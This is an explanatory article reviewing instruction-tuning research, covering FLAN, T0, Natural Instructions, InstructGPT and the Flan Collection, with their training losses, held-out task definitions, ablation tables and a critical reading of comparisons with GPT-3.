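# Instruction tuning of language models: what FLAN-style and InstructGPT-style results show about new tasks, user intent and images

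## What is instruction tuning, and which two kinds of evidence support it?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out tasks described in words. Developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on many tasks, each phrased in natural language, such as "translate this sentence", "summarise this email" or "say whether the second statement follows from the first". They hope the model will then respond properly to instructions in general, including those for tasks that were not in this further training.

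The classic evidence for instruction tuning comes from two lines of work from 2021 and 2022. At Google, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, trained a model called FLAN on them and tested it on types of task they had left out of training. FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's larger model from 2020, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written and ranked. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The two results support different conclusions, because the first measures performance on new tasks and the second measures the preferences of human judges.

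### Why a pretrained model may not answer

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, has a simple objective. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss that training reduces is

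$$L_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss, and a token given probability 1 adds nothing. LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter model that FLAN is built on, was trained this way on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia.

The formula does not distinguish a request from any other text. On the web, a question is often followed by an answer, but it may also be followed by another question, as on an exam paper, and a model that has learned these patterns well may continue in either way. When Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the sentence "The dog runs" with an instruction to translate it into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". The untuned model scored near zero on most tasks that require generated text when prompted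 with instructions like this one. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour in GPT-3, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same sort. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

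The failure does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability. Users of GPT-3 could often get it to do a task by changing the prompt, and two terms for this from its original paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), are still used. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt only describes the task, while in few-shot prompting it also includes several worked examples. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the original illustration, in which the prompt pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", gives a few more English–French pairs, and ends with "cheese" for the model to translate. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the examples affect its output only as part of the prompt's text.

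Examples in the prompt can help a good deal. On CommitmentBank, a small dataset where the model judges whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored 46.4% zero-shot and 82.1% with 32 examples. The test set has only 56 items, so these scores represent 26 and 46 correct answers and are imprecise. Still, a gap of 20 answers suggests that GPT-3 could do much of the task, but that a description alone was not enough to get it to do so. FLAN aimed to close that gap without asking the user for examples.

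### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each item in that set has a target answer, which the model learns to reproduce. Write $I$ for the instruction, $x$ for the input and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the target answer. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

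This is the pretraining loss summed over only the answer tokens. The instruction and the input still shape the model's predictions. Suppose the right answer is the single token "No". If the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention that researchers have questioned. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction tokens too, apart from fixed template text. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues gave prompt and answer tokens separate weights and trained 525 models to compare settings. They also cite a 2024 finding by Huerta-Enochian and Ko that a small weight on the prompt helps when the answers in the training data are short, and can be dropped without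 harm when they are long. One-word answers are common in converted datasets, so the choice may matter more for FLAN than for InstructGPT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still tells readers to set the loss to zero on everything except the assistant's response.

FLAN uses only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while InstructGPT follows SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second network trained on human rankings to score answers.

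Either way, the extra training is small. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI reports that training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and argues that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Wei and colleagues report that instruction tuning for FLAN took under 2% of the number of pretraining steps. OpenAI's explanation fits the few-shot results above, but the argument for it rests only on the small amount of training, which could in principle still teach a model something new.

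### New examples and new tasks

Machine-learning papers have always tested models on data that they did not train on. What was unusual in this work was the demand that the *task* be new as well. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, put the difference formally. Each task $t$ has a set of inputs $X_t$, a set of outputs $Y_t$ and an instruction $I_t$ that describes it. A conventional model learns a mapping $M(x) = y$ from training examples of one task, and the test consists of further examples of that task. This is instance-level generalisation. For task-level generalisation, which they also call cross-task generalisation, the model must produce

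$$M(I_t, x) = y \quad \text{for } t \in T_{\text{unseen}}, \qquad T_{\text{unseen}} \cap T_{\text{seen}} = \emptyset,$$

after training only on instructions, inputs and outputs from the tasks in $T_{\text{seen}}$. Tasks in the training set are held-in tasks, and tasks kept back for the test are held-out tasks.

The function must take the instruction as well as the input because the input alone does not determine the task. Mishra and colleagues derived two tasks from the reading-comprehension dataset Quoref, one to answer a question about a paragraph and the other to write such a question. A model given only the paragraph would have no way to determine which task to do.

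The definition leaves open how different a held-out task must be from the training tasks, and evidence about "new tasks" is weaker when the two are similar. The 61 tasks that Mishra and colleagues collected include 13 that involve generating questions. Their random split puts two of these in the test set and eleven in training, which meets the definition but lets the model train on very similar tasks. They therefore also ran stricter splits that hold out a whole category or a whole source dataset. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets into twelve clusters by task type and counted a dataset as unseen only if its entire cluster was absent from training. When they tested entailment, they also removed the paraphrase datasets from training, since two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other. They acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

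### One example in three forms

An item from CommitmentBank shows how the two kinds of training data differ. The premise is a transcript in which a woman talks about riding her exercise bike with the television on to pass the time, and ends by saying, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it". The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. The free-form request in the last row is invented.

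| Form | What the model receives | What counts as a good output |
|---|---|---|
| Bare dataset row | The transcript and the hypothesis, in two fields | One of three class labels |
| FLAN template | The transcript, then "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?", then a list of permitted answers | The word "No" |
| Free-form request | The transcript, then "My brother says this woman loves her bike. Is he right? I don't think he read to the end." | Whatever a contractor writes, or ranks highest |

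The bare row doesn't state the task. Before FLAN, a common remedy was to put a tag in front of the input. For example, prompts for T5, an earlier Google model, began with "cb" for the CommitmentBank dataset. Such a tag only works for datasets the model was trained on, because it names the task without describing it.

A template is a fixed wording that turns a dataset row into an instruction with an expected answer. Wei and colleagues wrote ten for each dataset and picked one at random for each training example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review where the dataset asks whether a review is positive. Without the list of permitted answers, a model that leans towards "yes" may spread its probability over many ways of saying so, which can leave "no" as the more probable answer. FLAN-style data consists of existing labelled datasets rewritten as instructions,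 with the original labels kept.

The free-form request has no label. The user wants to know about the woman's feelings and probably also wants the line that settles the argument, so a bare "No" would be accurate but a little unhelpful. To train on such a request, somebody must write a good answer or rank several answers from a model. InstructGPT-style data consists of prompts with these human demonstrations and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people trying out OpenAI's models. Some users stated the task outright, some gave a couple of examples, and others wrote only the start of a text, such as a story about a frog, and left the task to be inferred. Classification, which includes the entailment question, made up 3.5% of the prompts, while text generation made up 45.6%.

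One claim about instruction tuning is that it enables a model to do tasks it was not trained on. A separate claim is that it makes a model do what people want. Either could be true without the other. A model might judge entailment perfectly with no training on entailment and still give the public curt, misleading or dangerous replies. Another might please its users on everyday requests but fail at unfamiliar tasks. FLAN's scores on held-out task clusters bear on the first claim but don't measure what users prefer. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so the test prompts came from new people but did not necessarily involve new tasks. A preference for InstructGPT on those prompts is therefore not by itself evidence of what Mishra and colleagues call task-level generalisation.

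### What "doing what people want" means

The second claim needs a definition, which Ouyang and colleagues borrow from two earlier papers. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". A solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends, where a policy maps the agent's past actions and observations to a distribution over its next action. They consider only one agent and one user, and explicitly set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine the preferences of several people.

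Their proposal to learn intentions from feedback rests partly on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer takes as much work as giving one, but add that it holds again when the user also wants an explanation. In the bike example, a contractor must solve the entailment problem to rank "Yes" against "No", but ranking two explanations is easier than writing one.

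Intentions in this sense include unstated ones, since someone who asks a question normally wants a true answer without saying so. Ouyang and colleagues take a practical list of such wishes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that calls a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details, and redirects an ill-informed request, such as one for a website in assembly language. An honest assistant is accurate and calibrated (claims made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time). It must also be honest about its own abilities, so imitating a modest expert is not enough. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output and does not help with dangerous acts. Askell, Bai and colleagues note that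 what counts as harm varies between people and cultures.

These criteria can conflict with one another and with the 2018 definition. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the intention is clear, but a harmless assistant refuses. "Alignment with intent" is therefore a slightly loose name for InstructGPT's aim, which was to do what the user wants, including unstated wishes, within limits set by someone other than the user. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves undecided which agents a system should be aligned to. Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), calls the three criteria a pragmatic definition and raises the concern that such training may align models only "on the surface".

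InstructGPT's evaluation also measured user intent and honesty only indirectly. The contractors who judged the model's outputs had not written the customers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may read a request differently from how its author meant it. They measured whether the model's statements were true because they could not measure honesty, which would require comparing those statements with the model's beliefs.

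### Models that also take images

Both claims can be tested on a vision-language model (VLM), a language model connected to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images. A common design has three parts. The image encoder, a neural network, divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. For example, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels divided into squares of 14 by 14 yields 576 vectors. The language model can't take these vectors as input directly, so a connector, often just one or two network layers, converts them into vectors of the same length as the text token vectors. The language model, or backbone, then reads the converted vectors and the user's words as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. Other designs pass the image features into the backbone through additional attention layers. Visual instruction tuning trains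 a VLM on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and an answer. It can use the same SFT loss as before, with the image as part of the input $x$.

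## Does training on instructed tasks help with tasks the model has never seen?

In most published tests, training on instructed tasks helps with unseen tasks, but the size of the gain varies greatly with how closely the new task resembles the training tasks and which model serves as the baseline. The early evidence comes from three projects from 2021. Mishra and colleagues built a collection of tasks called Natural Instructions and trained a small model on it. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN, which has almost a thousand times as many parameters. Sanh, Webson and colleagues presented T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T0 came out of BigScience, an open research project with about 600 participants.

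### Learning from crowdworkers' instructions

Researchers who build language datasets often pay crowdworkers to write or label the items and give them written guidance. Mishra and colleagues built Natural Instructions by collecting this guidance from existing datasets, most of them for question answering, and splitting it into the smallest steps that make sense on their own. For example, the guidance for QASC, a set of science questions, has separate steps for combining two facts, writing a question and writing wrong answers to it. Natural Instructions contains 61 such tasks and 193,000 input-output pairs. Many of the tasks are intermediate steps that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

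Every instruction follows one schema. A title and a one-sentence prompt name the task, and a definition explains it in about 65 tokens on average. Further fields list points to emphasise and things to avoid. Worked examples follow, on average 4.9 good ones and 2.2 bad ones, with reasons each is good or bad and suggestions for fixing the bad ones. In one task, the model must write questions about how long an event lasts. The good example is the question of how long Jack played basketball, based on a sentence that describes him playing after school and then being very tired. The bad example is the question of how long a man did his homework, which the sentence already answers (two hours). Independent annotators who worked from instructions like these got more than 96% of 240 items right, so people find them clear.

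Mishra and colleagues trained one version of BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, on inputs with their instructions and another on the same inputs without them. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and a reference answer, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 100. They also ran GPT-3 on the test tasks with the full instructions.

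| Tasks held out of training | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve at random, two from each of six categories | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| The whole question-generation category | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Every task from QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the QASC question-generation task | 20 | 56 | 33 |

The gain on the random split is 19 points, although the abstract gives it as 19%. The score with instructions is about two and a half times the score without them. The 19-point figure is a little uncertain because the six category scores for the model without instructions average 15.5 rather than the reported 13, which would make the gain about 16 points.

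Much of this gain arises because the instruction identifies the task. On classification tasks, the model with instructions scored 52 and the model without them scored 0, because its input didn't list the permitted labels. Classification alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement across the six categories. Mishra and colleagues found better evidence of learning across tasks when they varied the number of training tasks. Adding training tasks raised scores on held-out tasks when the model had instructions, but made no real difference when it didn't.

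Some parts of the instruction also mattered more than others. With only the one-sentence prompt, BART averaged 20 on the random split. Adding the definition raised this to 30, again mostly because classification rose from 7 to 50. Adding good examples instead raised question generation from 27 to 53 but classification only from 7 to 14. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate the form of a question from a few examples, but that these do little to define a set of classes. Because the full instructions contain these examples, the main results measure few-shot performance on new tasks, not how well BART would do from a description alone.

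The model given only the instructions for each test task still had plenty of room for improvement. Separate BART models, each trained on one test task's own data, averaged 66, about twice the first model's score.

### Gains over the same model before tuning

FLAN and T0 used larger models and tested them zero-shot. For each cluster of datasets they tested, Wei and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on the other clusters, so "FLAN" is a family of models. Sanh and colleagues trained a single main model and held out four types of task at once: entailment, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or noun phrase refers to), sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences).

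A mixture of 62 datasets needs a rule for how often to draw from each one, because the largest would otherwise crowd out the rest. Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 training examples per dataset. They then set the probability of drawing from dataset $i$, which has $n_i$ examples, to

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\, 3000)}.$$

Under the cap, three datasets with 30,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples count as 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so they supply about 43%, 43% and 14% of the training examples. Without the cap, the largest would supply 73% and the smallest 2%. The cap limits only how often each dataset is sampled, and all 30,000 examples in the largest can still be drawn. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, which is roughly a ten-thousandth of the text the model had processed in pretraining.

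The most direct baseline for FLAN is LaMDA-PT, the same model before instruction tuning. The scores below are accuracies, except for translation, where they are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

| Held-out dataset | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14, English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
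| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| ANLI R1, difficult entailment items | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze, choosing the end of a story | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

A few examples in the prompt helped LaMDA-PT with translation and trivia about as much as instruction tuning did, so it could evidently do these tasks already. ANLI and StoryCloze are harder to explain this way, because examples helped little or not at all, while tuning added 8 points on ANLI and 13 on StoryCloze. Some of this gain may reflect the choice of prompts, since Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3 and did no prompt engineering for LaMDA-PT itself. FLAN's score of 47.7 on ANLI R1 is also modest, given that guessing among three labels yields 33.3.

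Instruction tuning also made the model easier to adapt through prompt tuning, in which researchers leave the model's parameters fixed and train only a short series of vectors placed in front of the input. With 32 training examples, LaMDA-PT reached 55.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and FLAN reached 77.5%. The instruction tuning for this FLAN model included no datasets from BoolQ's cluster.

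T0 also outperformed the model it was built on, a version of Google's T5. Sanh and colleagues compared the two models' median accuracy over all the prompts for each dataset. It rose from 51.8% to 81.2% on RTE, a two-way entailment dataset, and from 48.9% to 94.7% on StoryCloze. On the word-sense dataset, where guessing yields 50%, it rose only from 50.2% to 57.2%. The team acknowledges that T0 remains well behind models fine-tuned directly on the task being tested.

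Instruction tuning did not help on some tasks. In seven of FLAN's commonsense and coreference datasets, the task is to find the most likely way to finish a sentence or passage, and FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of them. On HellaSwag, which tests for the most plausible continuation of a short text, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues reason that instructions are largely redundant when the task is the same as the pretraining task. Sanh and colleagues tested this idea on T0 by removing the instructions from two such datasets. T0's score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, which fits the explanation, but its score on Winogrande, a coreference dataset, hardly changed.

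### Comparisons with GPT-3

All three teams also reported that their models beat GPT-3. These comparisons attracted the most attention but are harder to interpret, because the models differ in size, pretraining data and prompts as well as in instruction tuning.

The claim for BART is the weakest. BART led GPT-3 by 32 to 24 on the random split, but GPT-3 led by 33 to 17 when training had excluded all question generation. The prompts also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because they included the bad examples from the instructions. When Mishra and colleagues removed these, GPT-3's score rose from 24 to 44, while BART's rose from 32 to 35. BART had trained on prompts in this format and could learn to handle the bad examples, whereas GPT-3 had no such training. So on the same twelve tasks, which model scores higher depends on whether the prompt includes the bad examples. The team also left GPT-3's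 output limit at the default of 16 tokens, which may have cut off some longer answers.

It is also doubtful that this GPT-3 was untuned. The results label it "not fine-tuned", but the team ran it through an OpenAI engine named "davinci-instruct", while the base model's engine was named "davinci". Ouyang and colleagues mention that OpenAI was already offering earlier versions of InstructGPT, which it had trained on human demonstrations alone. An appendix by Mishra and colleagues lists "GPT3-Instruct" and "GPT3" separately, with scores of 47 and 13 on questions from Quoref. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a successor with more than 1,600 tasks, also distinguishes the two, using "davinci" for GPT-3 and "text-davinci-001" for InstructGPT.

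The label is therefore probably accurate only in the sense that Mishra and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 themselves. If so, the experiment compared a small model instruction-tuned on closely related tasks with a very large model instruction-tuned on other data. BART's lead over the base GPT-3 might have been larger, judging by the Quoref scores, but those cover only one task.

FLAN beat the published zero-shot scores of the base GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the prompt template that scored best on a development set of labelled examples from the held-out task. Choosing a template this way gives FLAN some help that a truly zero-shot test would not. The help was large on CommitmentBank, where the average template scored 64.1% and the chosen one 83.9%.

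GPT-3's published scores probably also benefited from the choice of prompt. Sanh and colleagues ran ten prompts for RTE through the base GPT-3. OpenAI's own prompt scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, barely above guessing. FLAN averaged 78.3% on RTE over all its templates, so its lead there does not depend on picking a good template. FLAN, given no examples, also beat few-shot GPT-3 on ten datasets.

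T0 provides the cleanest comparison of the three because Sanh and colleagues reported the median score across prompts instead of the best one, chose the final version of the model using only the training datasets, and kept every dataset from GPT-3's evaluation out of training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, all except HellaSwag and Winogrande, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. It did better than FLAN, which has twelve times as many parameters as T0, on RTE and CommitmentBank, but worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

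### Removing task clusters and instructions

A model could improve on new tasks because it has practised many others, because those tasks came with instructions, or for both reasons. Wei and colleagues tested this with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time.

They first varied the number of training clusters. With entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering factual questions without a source text) held out, they trained models on one to seven of the remaining clusters, starting with the one that had the most datasets. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Each new cluster also added datasets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, and it doesn't show which clusters helped most. In a separate test, going from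 one dataset per cluster to as many as four improved performance by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues found otherwise with T0. Its median scores rose on most datasets when they trained it on more prompts, which they think may be due to the greater variety of wording.

The second ablation kept the tasks and removed the instructions. One model trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another trained on inputs prefixed with a tag naming the task and dataset. The table shows the scores on four held-out clusters.

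| Training input | Test input | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Dataset tag | Dataset tag | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Dataset tag | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Bare input | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |

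The 18-point drop in the last row overstates what instructions contribute. That model was not trained on instructions, so both the format and the task were new to it in the test. The model given tags in both training and testing is a fairer comparison, and it scores 8 points below FLAN on average.

The tagged model scores higher on entailment, which Wei and colleagues attribute largely to the very small CommitmentBank test set, where it scored 83.9%. On the other four datasets, the two models average 54.3 and 54.2, effectively a tie. Instructions clearly helped with reading comprehension, closed-book questions and translation in this experiment, but there is no sign that they helped with entailment. The tags also carry some meaning, since one like "Translation: WMT'14 to French" describes the task in a few words. Sanh and colleagues claim only that prompts work as a format for training on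 many tasks. They decline to say why, because other researchers had questioned whether the meaning of a prompt affects the model.

### Small models

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved the two largest models on held-out tasks but made the three smallest worse. The researchers tentatively suggest that learning about 40 training tasks uses up a small model's entire capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation directly.

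Sanh and colleagues report gains for T0 models as small as 3 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold somewhere above 8 billion. They suggest two reasons for the difference: T5's pretraining began with filling gaps in text, which other research had found more effective than predicting the next token, and their prompts were longer and more varied than FLAN's.

The 3-billion-parameter T0, however, generalised to only some held-out tasks. Its median scores were clearly higher than those of the untuned 11-billion-parameter model on five of the eleven datasets, including StoryCloze (85.1% against 48.9%). On the other six, including all three rounds of ANLI, both models scored at or near chance.

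BART is far smaller still, but its results do not contradict FLAN's. Wei and colleagues compared each tuned model with the same model before tuning, while Mishra and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models, one with instructions and one without. BART's gain therefore shows that instructions improved the fine-tuning, but not whether the fine-tuning improved on the original BART. In reviewing this research, Ouyang and colleagues call better performance on held-out tasks "a consistent finding across studies" without mentioning that tuning harmed FLAN's small models. Later work found gains in small models too, so tuning does not always harm them.

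### How new the held-out tasks were

The three teams used "unseen" in different senses, and the differences affect the scores.

| Test | What the team kept out of training | What could remain in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, one task | That task | Other tasks from the same dataset, and similar tasks from other datasets |
| Natural Instructions, random split | Twelve tasks | Similar tasks from the same categories |
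| Natural Instructions, one dataset | Every task from that dataset | The same kinds of task from other datasets |
| Natural Instructions, one category | Every task of that kind | Other tasks on the same source texts |
| FLAN | The whole cluster, plus clusters judged too similar | Tasks in other clusters that draw on the same skills |
| T0 | Four task types at once | Paraphrase tasks, and questions that involve coreference |

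In Natural Instructions, BART scored 46 on question generation under the random split, when training included eleven other question-generation tasks, and 17 when the whole category was held out. The test tasks were not identical, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the large drop suggests that BART had learned a good deal about writing questions from the similar tasks. The drop for answer generation was much smaller, from 25 to 19. A single figure for "performance on unseen tasks" can hide this kind of difference.

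FLAN's rule is stricter than the random split, but it relies on judgements such as the decision to remove paraphrase data before testing entailment. Sanh and colleagues kept that data. They argue that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, and that one of them had found almost no paraphrases among the entailment examples in ANLI and RTE. They also cite an earlier experiment in which training a model on paraphrases beforehand made it worse at RTE. But they held out sentence completion, partly because it may be too similar to entailment. They concede that their question-answering datasets may contain questions about coreference, and that finding and removing them all would be impractical.

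Researchers can depend less on such judgements by using tasks that other people designed to be unusual. Sanh and colleagues tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of difficult tests that includes logic puzzles and questions about common misconceptions. T0 scored higher than its untuned base on all 14, with gains ranging from 37.5 points on a test of combining concepts to half a point on StrategyQA, a question-answering task. Some of these gains are too small to count for much, such as the rise from 50.0% to 51.8% on syllogisms.

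A held-out task may also have appeared in pretraining, so both teams searched their pretraining text for test items. Sanh and colleagues found matches for 9% of the HellaSwag items they checked and for about 5% of the statements a model must judge in RTE, many of them short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". For ANLI, where most of the passages came from the web, they found almost none of the statements. Wei and colleagues rescored FLAN on the items with no overlap and found no general drop. On RTE, for example, it scored 84.2% on those items and 84.1% on the full set. The check was of little use by itself for ANLI R1, because only 14 of 1,000 items had no overlap, but nearly all of the overlap was in the background passages, which do not contain the answers.

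These searches can find copies of test items, but they cannot rule out other examples of the same task. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which is the data someone would collect to train a model on closed-book questions. FLAN's fine-tuning excluded closed-book questions when the team tested the model on them, but the web pages in its pretraining data probably included many quizzes.

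## Which features of the training mixture produce the generalisation?

Variety in the tasks and their formats matters most, while extra examples of the same tasks add little. The three projects from 2021 could not establish this, because their models differ in base model, tasks and prompts all at once. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) therefore fine-tuned T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, many times and varied only the data and its presentation.

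Their data, called Flan 2022, combines the original FLAN datasets with those behind T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and adds tasks in dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 1,836 tasks. Chung, Hou and colleagues had already used it in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) to train two families of models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM.

### Prompts, inversions and weights

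FLAN and T0 trained mostly on zero-shot prompts, while Flan 2022 mixes zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. For an invented question such as "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve cost?", a zero-shot template presents the question alone, with "£8" as the target answer. A few-shot template puts two, three or five solved problems before the question. A chain-of-thought template adds an instruction to show the reasoning, so the target becomes "Twelve pens are four lots of three, and four times £2 is £8."

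Input inversion swaps a training example's input and output. Given "£8" and the reasoning, the model has to write the question about pens. Longpre and colleagues also gave the model the current turn of a dialogue and asked for the conversation before it, or gave it code and asked for the problem the code solves. They added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

Source balancing sets how much of the training data comes from each collection. Without it, the collection with the most tasks dominates. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *OPT-IML*, a similar project at Meta, that without balancing, 71% of their training examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions and only 5% from FLAN. Flan 2022 takes 25% of its mixture from Super-NaturalInstructions, 28% from T0's collection and 46% from a blend of FLAN with the dialogue and programming tasks.

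Longpre and colleagues removed these components one at a time and tested each model on eight held-in tasks, five sets of reasoning problems and two held-out benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). MMLU has 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects such as science, business and health. BBH has 23 tasks on which PaLM, a large Google model, had done worse than human raters. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

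| Training mixture | Held-in tasks | Reasoning problems | MMLU | BBH | BBH, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| No balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
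| No few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 18.6 / 23.3 |

Most of these changes barely affect performance on the held-in tasks but substantially lower it on the held-out ones. Removing inversion lowers zero-shot MMLU by 8.6 points, yet a developer who checked only the held-in tasks would conclude that inversion is useless.

The abstract's claim that mixing prompt formats improves performance "in all settings" is slightly too strong. Dropping the few-shot templates raised the zero-shot score on reasoning problems from 35.8 to 38.9 and on BBH from 26.2 to 27.6. The other eight scores fell, including zero-shot MMLU, so training with worked examples usually helps even when the user supplies none. The proportions don't need to be exact. In a separate experiment, as little as 5% few-shot data markedly improved zero-shot performance, and scores peaked anywhere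 between 10% and 90%.

The result for inversion is harder to explain. The older collections already contained some inverted tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer, so Longpre and colleagues created new inversions only for the dialogue, programming and reasoning data. Leaving out the new inversions lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points, compared with 2.8 for leaving out the chain-of-thought data. It isn't obvious why guessing the earlier part of a conversation should help with a business exam. Longpre and colleagues regard inversion as an easy way to add variety, but this doesn't explain why it should matter more than the reasoning data. The scores are reported without margins of error, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

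### What the right balance depends on

To choose the mixture weights, Longpre and colleagues first gave every source an equal share, then left out one source at a time. MMLU fell from 47.3 to 44.7 without the T0 datasets that were new to FLAN, and to 45.7 without the FLAN data. Leaving out any other source lowered MMLU by half a point or less. Without the chain-of-thought data, the score on reasoning problems fell from 41.4 to 29.1. They then adjusted the weights partly by intuition. The weighted mixture scored 48.1 on MMLU, only 0.8 points above equal shares, and did slightly worse on reasoning problems. In the full ablation, however, balancing added 4.9 points on zero-shot MMLU, so the two comparisons probably start from different baselines.

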